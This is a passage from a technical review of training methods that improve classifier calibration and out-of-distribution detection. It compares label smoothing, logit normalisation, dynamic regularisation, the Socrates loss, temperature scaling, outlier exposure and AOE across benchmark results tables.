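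| Smoothing strength | Sketches accepted, 50-layer network | Errors on those sketches | All errors, 50-layer network | All errors, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 74 | 168 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 296 | 470 | 260 |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 549 | 774 | 357 |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 647 | 905 | 548 |

Each network accepted about 9,100 images. Smoothing at the standard strength nearly tripled the errors of the 50-layer network and doubled those of the transformer, even though it lowered the error rate over the whole combined set. Most of the 50-layer network's extra errors were on sketches.

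The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100, film reviews and two tables of customer data. It was weaker on the tables, perhaps because networks fit such simple data well. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that on four of their five datasets, label smoothing made confidence worse at ranking right predictions above wrong ones, after allowing for differences in accuracy.

### Repairing the ranking

The damage is partly reversible, because the top logit still carries information that the softmax discards. Logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva proposed in 2024, replaces confidence with another score when the classifier decides whether to abstain:

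score = (top logit − mean logit) / (Σ |logit − mean logit|^p)^(1/p)

The developer picks the exponent p on held-out labelled data. Xia and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 8.

Suppose a network has 100 classes. The two highest logits are 10 and 8 for one image and 14 and 12 for another, and all the others are 0. Softmax gives both images a confidence of about 0.88. With p = 5, the score is 0.95 for the first image and 0.93 for the second, so the image with the higher logits now ranks lower. In a smoothed network, wrong predictions tend to have higher top logits than correct ones at the same confidence, so the score moves mistakes down the ranking.

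Logit normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones in selective classification, and they kept any gain in accuracy. It made little difference to ordinary networks, whose top logits don't separate right predictions from wrong ones in this way. The normalised score isn't a probability, so a developer who also needs calibrated confidence has to compute it separately.

Making the smoothing s negative would reverse the push on the top logit, but the loss would then have no lower bound. With ten classes and s = −0.1, for example, the targets are 1.09 for the correct class and −0.01 for each of the others, so the network can keep lowering its loss by driving the wrong classes' probabilities towards zero. Xia and colleagues show that negative smoothing can make training unstable.

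Less is known about OOD detection, which Xia and colleagues left to later work. They did find that label smoothing made energy, a score that depends mostly on the top logit, much worse at picking out misclassified images. Smoothing may also harm OOD detection, because it holds down the top logit on familiar images that the network classifies correctly, while nothing in the loss acts directly on unfamiliar ones. The two groups could therefore become harder to separate.

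Better calibration doesn't guarantee better out-of-distribution detection. Ni and colleagues' method retrains the last part of the network while randomly switching off some of its weights. It cut the average expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 2.3%, but raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images only from 78.7% to 79.1%.

### Acting only on very confident examples

If the problem is that logits grow too far, a penalty could leave an example alone until they do. Margin-based label smoothing works like this. It adds a penalty for every logit that trails the top one by more than a margin m:

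Σ max(0, top logit − logit k − m)

With a margin of 6, a gap of 4 has no penalty and a gap of 9 has a penalty of 3. Ordinary label smoothing penalises gaps both above and below a single best value. Adaptive label smoothing (ACLS) also acts only beyond a margin, but it smooths more strongly as the logits become more extreme. The table gives the average ECE in percent from experiments by Ni and colleagues, who used four networks for each CIFAR dataset and one for TinyImageNet.

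| Dataset | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Margin-based | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 5.5 | 2.5 | 10.2 | 2.4 |

Both selective versions were better calibrated than plain label smoothing on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that the networks are far more overconfident on CIFAR-100, so a penalty that stops at the margin may stop too early. The three kinds of smoothing had nearly the same accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, but on TinyImageNet the margin-based version reached only 56.6%, compared with about 61% for the other two. Ni and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

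Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Output Smoothing Regularization*, also pick out examples on which the network is very confident, but they do so to get more training signal from them. They noticed that a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 gave more than 10,000 of the 50,000 training images a confidence above 0.99 by epoch 50 of 300. Those images contribute almost nothing to the gradient from then on. The method selects training images that the network classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.99 and penalises differences among the logits of the wrong classes, leaving the top logit as it is.

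Despite the name, this doesn't lower confidence. If the logits are 8, 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.9972. Changing the last two to 1 and 1 raises it to 0.9982. This holds in general because, for a given average, the exponentials of the wrong logits have the smallest sum when those logits are equal.

The method did raise a 50-layer network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 77.3%, a much larger gain than the 0.2 points that Cheng and colleagues quote from Szegedy's work on label smoothing. However, they report the best accuracy reached at any point in training, which favours whichever method's accuracy fluctuates more. They didn't measure ECE, and there is little reason to use the method for calibration, since the penalty by itself raises confidence.

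### Acting only on the hardest examples

Han and colleagues take the opposite approach and lower confidence on the examples the network does worst on. Their method, dynamic regularisation, does the following at each training step:

1. Compute the ordinary loss for every example in the batch.
2. Rank the examples by loss and select a fixed share η with the highest losses.
3. Train on the selected examples with only a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, ignoring their labels.
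4. Train on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy.

Dynamic regularisation is similar to DCM, which lowers confidence on misclassified validation images. But DCM selects its examples once, from held-out data, while dynamic regularisation selects them again in every batch, so an example can get the penalty in one epoch and ordinary training in the next.

Han and colleagues created examples that no network could learn properly by relabelling the images in two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. They gave each of these images a random label from the remaining classes, in both the training and test data. They also used Food-101, ImageNet photographs with altered backgrounds, and tumour slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. The table gives ECE and accuracy in percent.

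| Test data | ECE, ordinary | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, dynamic | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, some random labels | 14.2 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 77.9 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-100, some random labels | 23.8 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 60.8 | 62.7 |
| Food-101 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 3.7 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Altered backgrounds | 6.3 | 9.9 | 1.3 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| New hospital | 8.7 | 13.2 | 6.4 | 85.8 | 87.5 |

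Dynamic regularisation improved both ECE and accuracy on every dataset. The effect was largest when measured only on the randomly labelled images, where ECE fell from 64.3% to 15.4% for CIFAR-100 and from 55.7% to 10.2% for CIFAR-10. No classifier can do better than chance on those images, so it should have low confidence on them.

The penalty matters, not just the removal of bad labels. When Han and colleagues dropped the high-loss examples from each batch, ECE on the first dataset was 18.5%, worse than with ordinary training. A network that isn't trained on the hard examples gets no signal to lower its confidence on them.

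However, focal loss did better on two of the datasets. It multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so examples with p near 1 count for very little. A variant, dual focal loss, reached an ECE of 0.8% on Food-101 and 2.9% on the new hospital's slides.

The developer also has to choose η. In the CIFAR experiments, the method worked best when η was close to the true share of random labels, 20%, which nobody would know for ordinary data. If η is too high, the method discards good labels. A rare kind of tumour that the network is slow to learn would also have a high loss, so the method could keep training the network to be unsure about it instead of to recognise it.

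Han and colleagues also prove that their method has a lower calibration error than label smoothing in a simple linear model with two classes. In that model, though, the label-smoothed classifier is underconfident, so the proof doesn't explain why the method helps networks that start out overconfident.

### The Socrates loss

Instead of spreading doubt over the real classes, a classifier can put it in a class of its own. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, add an "unknown" class to the output, although no training example has that label. The loss for one example is

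−(1 − p_y)^γ × [t ln p_y + β(1 − t) ln p_u]

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_u that of "unknown". The other parts work as follows:

- The factor (1 − p_y)^γ comes from focal loss and reduces the weight of easy examples.
- The target t starts at 1. After each epoch, it moves a small step towards the network's current p_y, so it falls furthest on examples that the network keeps getting wrong.
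- The weight β is the highest probability of any class other than the correct one, minus p_u. It is zero when "unknown" already ranks above every wrong class.

The pull towards "unknown" applies to an example only when some wrong class ranks above "unknown", and it is strong only if t has also fallen. No rule selects the examples in advance.

Suppose the network gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.50 for dog, 0.30 for fox, 0.05 for cat and 0.15 for "unknown", with t = 0.8. Then β is 0.15, and the "unknown" term has a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, compared with 0.8 for the correct class. If the network instead gives dog 0.05, fox 0.90, cat 0.02 and "unknown" 0.03, and t has dropped to 0.5, then β is 0.87 and the "unknown" term has a weight of 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.44, almost as much as the 0.5 for the correct class.

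When Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues removed one part of the loss at a time, ECE rose most without the focal factor, so the "unknown" class isn't the main source of the improvement. The full loss still did better than plain focal loss on CIFAR-100 with a 16-layer network, reaching an ECE of 3.5% compared with 7.5% at similar accuracy.

### What remains after temperature scaling

Most papers on training penalties compare them with an uncalibrated network, but a developer can nearly always apply temperature scaling to that network. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues did compare them with a temperature-scaled network. The table shows accuracy and ECE in percent.

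| Dataset and network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Socrates | ECE, ordinary | ECE, ordinary + temperature | ECE, Socrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 layers | 88.5 | 88.4 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| House numbers, 16 layers | 97.2 | 97.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Food-101, 34 layers | 78.3 | 77.7 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 16 layers | 72.1 | 71.3 | 13.2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 110 layers | 77.8 | 77.4 | 10.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
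| CIFAR-100, transformer | 49.0 | 49.1 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained transformer | 71.0 | 91.8 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 5.3 |

The Socrates loss gives a lower ECE than uncalibrated networks in five of the seven rows, but temperature scaling removes most of that advantage. The scaled ordinary network has the lower ECE in three rows and is within 0.3 points of Socrates in two more. Socrates is clearly better calibrated only on Food-101. In the last row, the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning varied by about 19 points between runs, so that result reflects unstable training more than confidence.

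Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to the Socrates networks, and it made ECE worse every time. On Food-101, ECE rose from 0.8% to 7.3%. The most likely cause seems to be a problem with how they fitted the temperature. They say that temperature scaling can only correct overconfidence, which can't be right, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence and a temperature of 1 changes nothing.

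Vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logit separately after training, gives a fairer comparison because it worked on both kinds of network. When both were scaled this way, Socrates had the lower ECE in five of the seven rows, but the differences were mostly under half a point. The largest was 2.7% against 4.0%, on CIFAR-100 with 16 layers. The training loss therefore seems to improve calibration, but by much less than the comparison with uncalibrated networks suggests.

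Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, got a similar result with seven losses, including cross-entropy and focal loss. They measured class-wise ECE, which checks the probability of every class separately and averages the errors. The values are small because most of these probabilities are close to zero. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, they ranged from 0.180% to 0.272% before temperature scaling and from 0.175% to 0.205% after it, so temperature scaling removed about two thirds of the spread.

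Focal loss needed a temperature below 1 on all ten combinations of dataset and network, which means it had made the networks underconfident. According to Zhou and colleagues, Wang and colleagues argued in 2021 that focal loss also does lasting harm because it can erase information about which inputs are difficult. Recalibration after training then has less information to use.

Zhou and colleagues' own loss gives little weight to the training examples with the lowest confidence. After temperature scaling, models trained with this loss still had a lower class-wise ECE than models trained with cross-entropy in eight of the ten cases. But the clearest gains were on CIFAR-10, where the loss also reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 2.1 points, which temperature scaling alone would not have done.

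For familiar data, temperature scaling is the better first step if the developer has held-out labels. A training penalty makes more sense without such labels, or when other people will fine-tune the network, because a temperature fitted to the original outputs may not suit the new ones. A penalty can also improve how the classifier ranks inputs by confidence, which temperature scaling leaves largely unchanged. Label smoothing tends to make that ranking worse, so it is a poor choice for a classifier that will abstain.

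### When the data change

Training penalties are more useful when the data change. A developer fits the temperature to familiar data, and it stays the same even if accuracy later drops from 95% to 70%. A network trained to be less confident on difficult inputs might lower its confidence without any adjustment.

The results so far are encouraging for some penalties but not for label smoothing. In Han and colleagues' experiments, dynamic regularisation reduced ECE on images with altered backgrounds and on slides from a new hospital, while label smoothing raised it on both. Ni and colleagues tested 15 methods on CIFAR images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage. ECE rose sharply for most methods, including several designed for calibration, but stayed relatively low for their own.

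Neither group included an ordinary network with temperature scaling in these tests, and Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues didn't test the Socrates loss on shifted data. On familiar data, most of the benefit disappeared in comparison with such a network, so it is unclear how much would remain on shifted data. A developer can check this by fitting a temperature for each network on the same familiar held-out data, keeping it fixed, and comparing the networks on labelled examples from the new setting.

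## Lowering confidence on inputs unlike the training data

Photographs with altered backgrounds and slides from a new hospital still show classes the classifier has learned. A classifier can also receive inputs that belong to none of its classes, such as house numbers sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Every prediction on these inputs is wrong, so its confidence should be as low as possible. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because its loss has no term for inputs outside the training data. A developer can add such a term, but has to choose examples for it without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the classifier will receive.

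### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the most common type of network gives predictions with confidence close to 1 on inputs that are far enough away. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. A straight line away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each logit then changes at a constant rate along the line, so the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others keeps growing, and confidence approaches 1. The exceptions are directions in which classes tie for the highest rate, and nothing in ordinary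 training produces such ties.

Suppose that in the last region the logits of three classes at distance x are 0.5x + 1, 0.3x + 2 and 0.1x + 3.

| Distance | Logits | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6, 5, 4 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 11, 8, 5 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 26, 17, 8 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 101, 62, 23 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |

Temperature scaling only moves the problem further out.

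The theorem applies directly only to inputs that can grow without limit, such as incomes or sensor readings, and not to photographs, whose pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a constant until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers, and most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images. Confidence is also too high on valid images. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80 on house numbers, where the lowest possible value is 0.10.

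Hein and colleagues tried to fix this by training networks to have low confidence on noise images. They also tested a stronger version, which searches near each noise image for the point where confidence is highest, then lowers it there. The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Worst case near noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
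| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Both versions left accuracy about the same and greatly lowered confidence on house numbers, which neither had used in training. They had no effect on confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the ones the network was trained to classify. Noise is easy to tell from a photograph, so a network can learn to be unsure about noise without learning anything about unfamiliar animals.

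### From generated outliers to real ones

An earlier approach was to generate training examples close to the familiar data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a forward KL penalty towards the uniform distribution on examples from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. Each training step has three parts:

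1. Train the discriminator to distinguish generated images from training images.
2. Train the generator to fool the discriminator, and also to produce images on which the classifier's output is nearly flat.
3. Train the classifier with cross-entropy on the training images and the penalty on the generated ones.

The generator has to produce images that resemble the training data but leave the classifier unsure, so they should lie just outside the familiar classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of scene photographs rejected rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 46.3% to 98.9% for a classifier of house numbers. These results are probably too optimistic, because Lee and colleagues chose the penalty weight and other settings using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar source.

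They also tested the penalty with real outliers, and the results depended heavily on which outliers they chose. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers, it rejected 99.8% of new house numbers, up from 13.7%, but the share of scenes it rejected fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. In the reverse experiment, a house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers rejected almost every unfamiliar image of every kind. The network apparently learned to reject unfamiliar images in general from CIFAR-10's varied photographs, but learned only to recognise house numbers when those were the outliers.

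Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found two problems with generating outliers near the boundary. First, the GAN covered only part of the boundary, even with two-dimensional data. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) proposed a generator that covers it much better. Second, even when Vernekar and colleagues completely surrounded two clusters of points with outliers, the network still had high confidence on many points further out. The penalty flattens the output at the boundary, but beyond it the logits can grow apart again, as in the theorem. Drawing outliers from the whole test area solved this, but no finite sample can cover an unbounded space.

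Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, dropped the generator and used large collections of real data. Outlier exposure works as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a large and varied set of outliers, and remove any that also appear in the familiar data or the test outliers.
3. Fine-tune on the cross-entropy for familiar data plus λ times the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution on the outliers.
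4. In use, reject inputs whose confidence is below a threshold.

Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and kept the test sources out of both training and tuning. The outliers came from 80 million web pictures for small images and from Wikipedia sentences for text. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over several unfamiliar sources. Data-Driven Confidence Minimization later used the same loss with different examples.

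| Classifier | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Newsgroup posts, by topic | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| Questions, by type | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| Film reviews, by sentiment | 61.6 | 89.3 |

The improvements were large for both images and text. The house-number classifier became better at detecting emojis, although its training outliers were ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried making outliers by distorting images with noise, but the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting anything else.

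### Results on a current benchmark

Outlier exposure looks less impressive in recent tests. OpenOOD v1.5 divides its test sources into near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which don't. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near and house numbers are far. Wan and colleagues ran a wide range of methods on this benchmark in 2026. The table shows FPR95 in percent for some of them, including these:

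- LogitNorm, the method of Wei and colleagues, divides the logits by the length of the logit vector during training and uses no outliers.
- MixOE blends familiar images with outliers.
- OCL puts outliers in a class of their own.
- NPOS trains on synthetic outliers.
- AOE is Wan and colleagues' own variant of outlier exposure.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
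|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.17 | 31.72 | 54.80 | 58.70 | 54.82 | 35.43 |
| LogitNorm | 29.34 | 13.81 | 62.89 | 53.61 | 57.80 | 25.31 |
| Outlier exposure | 19.84 | 13.13 | 30.73 | 54.82 | 52.55 | 35.18 |
| MixOE | 51.45 | 33.84 | 55.22 | 63.88 | 57.95 | 40.12 |
| OCL | 22.64 | 14.44 | 30.49 | 51.10 | 51.64 | 34.30 |
| NPOS | 32.64 | 20.59 | 63.36 | 51.13 | 62.09 | 21.76 |
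| AOE | 17.44 | 10.62 | 30.09 | 46.12 | 50.83 | 33.08 |

Wan and colleagues followed OpenOOD's protocol but reversed its definition of FPR95. The rows can be compared with each other under either definition.

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure cuts near-OOD errors by more than half. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it barely changes the far-OOD error, and AUROC falls from 90.13% to 88.21%. LogitNorm, which uses no outliers, reaches 93.31%. Outlier exposure may not help here because the outliers were photographs from the other 800 ImageNet classes, which may teach the network little about very different images such as textures. Outlier exposure also lowers accuracy on familiar images by 0.4 to 0.6 points on all three datasets.

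The near-OOD results on the CIFAR datasets are also less general than they seem. The training outliers and one of the two near-OOD test sets both came from Tiny ImageNet, though they shared no categories. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 0.21% on the Tiny ImageNet test images but 61.26% on CIFAR-10, so the average of 30.73% combines a nearly perfect result with a very poor one. VOS, which uses synthetic outliers, did slightly better on CIFAR-10, at 59.23%. The same pattern appears with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, where the two rates were 2.97% and 36.71%. A developer whose outliers come from a different source than the unfamiliar inputs in deployment should expect results closer to the higher figures.

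### Whether flat targets erase too much

Wan and colleagues blame some of these weaknesses on the uniform target. A school bus isn't in any of the CIFAR-10 classes, but it looks more like a truck than a cat. The uniform target still trains the network to give both classes the same probability. Wan and colleagues call this over-softening. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), instead uses the network's own temperature-softened output as the target.

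Suppose the network gives a school bus the logits 4 for truck, 2 for car and 0 for cat, so the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With a temperature of 2, the target is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Truck still has the highest probability, and the forward KL gradient on its logit is 0.20, compared with 0.53 for a flat target.

The temperature is learned during training, within limits of 1 and 10. In the main version, one part of the loss pulls the softened target towards the uniform distribution, which raises the temperature. Another part pulls the target and the network's output together, which lowers the temperature towards 1. The temperature usually settled between 1.5 and 2, then fell slightly near the end of training.

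The theory behind AOE is weaker than Wan and colleagues suggest. They derive an upper limit on the separation between familiar inputs and outliers, measured as the difference in average confidence, and conclude that too much flattening reduces it. But for a given confidence on familiar inputs, the limit (apart from a remainder term) is highest when every outlier has an exactly flat output, because confidence can't go lower. If flat targets do harm, they must do it by affecting other inputs. For example, a network that recognises trucks and buses by the same features can't become unsure about buses without losing some confidence on trucks.

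AOE also doesn't preserve the relations permanently. As the network's output on a bus gets flatter, so does the target computed from it. At any temperature above 1, only a flat output equals its own softened copy. Trained on outliers alone, AOE would therefore reach the same end point as outlier exposure, but more slowly.

An experiment in the same paper can test the explanation. Wan and colleagues replaced the softened output with other targets, including random ones that contain no information about which classes an outlier resembles. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

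| Target for outliers | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (outlier exposure) | 19.84 | 13.13 | 30.73 | 54.82 |
| One random class | 20.54 | 15.47 | 30.99 | 51.23 |
| Random probabilities | 19.20 | 14.04 | 30.39 | 50.19 |
| Softened output, temperature 4.5 | 18.70 | 11.35 | 31.92 | 46.30 |
| Softened output, temperature 5.5 | 19.37 | 13.89 | 32.42 | 45.64 |
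| Softened output, learned temperature | 17.44 | 10.62 | 30.09 | 46.12 |

The largest improvement is on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, where AOE lowers the error by 8.7 points. Random probabilities lower it by 4.6 points, so about half of the gain doesn't depend on relations between outliers and classes. If the random targets favour no class overall, they average out to the uniform target, so it's odd that they help. Some of the difference may be chance, since the results for random probabilities had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across runs.

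The rest of that gain is also hard to attribute to relations, because house numbers, which resemble none of the CIFAR-100 classes, account for nearly four fifths of the 8.7 points. With a WideResNet, a larger type of network, AOE lowered the error only from 36.30% to 35.04%. Switching to that network with ordinary outlier exposure was more effective than adding AOE to the original one. The evidence that relations help is stronger on CIFAR-10, where AOE improved results on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, while random targets hardly helped on near-OOD inputs and made results worse on far-OOD ones.

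AOE is still a reasonable choice for developers who already use outlier exposure, because it adds almost no computation to training and none in use. Wan and colleagues found that adding it to other outlier methods usually improved them too. But on ImageNet-200, its far-OOD AUROC of 89.24% is still below that of ordinary training.

### Other ways to train against outliers

The theorem about distant inputs suggests a reason to give outliers their own class. Keeping confidence low far from the training data with a flat target requires several logits to grow at exactly the same rate, while an outlier class only needs its own logit to grow fastest. Vernekar and colleagues found that this worked in a two-dimensional experiment even when the training outliers lay only near the boundary, but they couldn't prove that it always would. On OpenOOD, the outlier-class method OCL was within four points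 of outlier exposure in every column, so the advantage largely disappears with real images.

An outlier class also changes how low confidence appears in the network's output. The network can assign nearly all the probability to the outlier class and a tiny probability to each real class. A developer who uses the maximum probability as the confidence score has to leave the outlier class out of that maximum, or the inputs the network should reject will get high scores.

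Energy-margin losses, which act on the overall size of the logits, have produced conflicting results. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found them worse than outlier exposure. Detectors trained with an energy-margin loss accepted 18.2% of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.8% for outlier exposure. On the full ImageNet, the figures were 66.9% and 61.9%. But in a test on plant diseases, described below, an energy loss did much better than outlier exposure.

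MixOE blends familiar images with outliers to produce training examples between the two groups, but the evidence that this helps is weak. On OpenOOD, it did worse than ordinary training in every column of the results table. Shen and colleagues, who used a different network and different test sets, found it about as good as outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 but considerably worse on ImageNet.

Synthetic outliers have improved since the early GANs. On ImageNet-200, NPOS had the lowest far-OOD error of the methods in the OpenOOD table without using any real outliers, but it also had the highest near-OOD error. A developer who mainly expects very different inputs could reasonably choose NPOS or LogitNorm and avoid collecting outliers, but neither is a good choice for ImageNet-200 if the unfamiliar inputs are likely to resemble the familiar classes.

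Another option is to look at the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before the logits, and leave the output alone. Shen and colleagues' method, RecOE, learns two small sets of directions in this feature space, one that captures most of the variation among familiar inputs and one that captures most of the variation among outliers. It then reconstructs a new input's features from each set and compares how much information each reconstruction loses. On ImageNet, RecOE accepted 36.3% of unfamiliar images, compared with 61.9% for outlier exposure.

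Even so, outliers aren't always necessary for a good result. Mahalanobis++, which also scores an input by its features but uses no outliers, accepted 49.5% in the same test, though it ran on a less accurate version of the network, so the comparison with outlier exposure isn't exact. RecOE also depends on its outliers. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE's AUROC was 80.8%, five points below that of outlier exposure, although it accepted fewer unfamiliar images at the usual threshold. Feature scores can identify inputs to reject, but they don't lower the classifier's confidence, so they don't help anyone who uses the output probabilities directly.

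### Guarantees away from the data

None of these penalties guarantees low confidence on inputs that weren't in the training set. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained such a guarantee by changing the model as well as the loss. They added two density estimates, which measure how common inputs like x are among the familiar data and among the outliers. If r is the familiar density divided by the outlier density, the final probability of class k is

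(r × p_k + λ/K) / (r + λ)

Here p_k is the network's own softmax probability, and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The final output is a weighted average of the network's output and the uniform distribution. It is close to the network's output when r is large and nearly uniform when r is close to zero. The averaging never changes the predicted class.

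The guarantee therefore requires r to shrink to zero far from the data, even if the network's own confidence grows to 1. Meinke and Hein ensure this by building each density from bell curves (Gaussians) and making those for outliers wider. Suppose there is one input feature, both densities are centred at 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for familiar data and 2 for outliers. With ten classes and a network that is always completely certain, the final confidence is:

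| Distance from the centre | Density ratio r | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

With more features, r at the centre is much larger. For ten features with the same standard deviations, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a prediction there that would otherwise have a confidence of 1 still has a confidence of 0.999.

The same model gives an upper limit on confidence for every input within a chosen distance of a given point. For ten classes, confidence stays below 0.11 if the limit on r throughout that neighbourhood is below about 1/89. Meinke and Hein searched such neighbourhoods around noise images for the inputs with the highest confidence. Every other method they tested failed on at least one dataset, even those that gave the original noise images low confidence.

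The guarantee is much less useful for near-OOD inputs because it depends on distances between images, measured on pixel values that Meinke and Hein rescaled to fit the data. By that measure, a photograph of an unknown animal can be as close to the training images as a photograph of a known one. The classifier then relies on the network's own output, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Anyone with the model's files could also remove the density estimates, just as they could remove a separate temperature model. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later addressed overconfidence far from the training data in ordinary networks with a single set of weights.

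### A test on apple leaves

Standard benchmarks use the same few image collections, so it helps to test methods on a specialised task too. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared several methods on a classifier that sorts photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The training outliers were 1,600 varied photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the five classes, and AUROC, both in percent.

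| Method | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate yes/no output per class | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy margins | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| WOODS | 91.6 | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |
| Extra outlier class | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The ordinary classifier tended to be more confident about flowers than about leaves. (Shah's text gives its AUROC on flowers as 58% instead of 41.5%, which would still be poor.) Outlier exposure greatly improved detection without reducing accuracy. The energy loss improved detection further but lowered accuracy by about one point.

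Shah recommends the energy loss and treats the extra class as an upper bound because it has access to labelled outliers. However, outlier exposure and the energy loss used the same 1,600 photographs, also labelled as outliers. The extra class started from different weights and used separate yes/no outputs, which improved detection even without outliers, so its loss may not explain its whole lead. Still, it was the most accurate classifier and nearly perfect at detection, so a developer with a similar task should try it first.

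The test was also easier than a real orchard would be. Every familiar image showed an apple leaf and no outlier did, so a network could do well by only learning to recognise apple leaves. The test included no apple leaves with diseases outside the five classes, which would be much harder cases and probably more important to a grower.

Hendrycks and colleagues had found that training with outliers from the start can work better than fine-tuning. Shah couldn't get this to converge with only about 10,000 leaf images, but fine-tuning worked with a low learning rate and an initial period of training on classification. When the learning rate and λ were both too high, the penalty outweighed the classification loss and the network gave nearly flat outputs on leaves as well.

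WOODS was harder still to train. It adjusts the weights of its constraints automatically, and in early runs one weight grew above 20, which made validation accuracy fall by 20%. Shah had to cap the weight at 5, loosen the limit on false alarms and adjust the constraint weights more slowly. On a small dataset, a developer should therefore monitor confidence on familiar validation images during training, since a sudden drop is a sign that the penalty is too strong.

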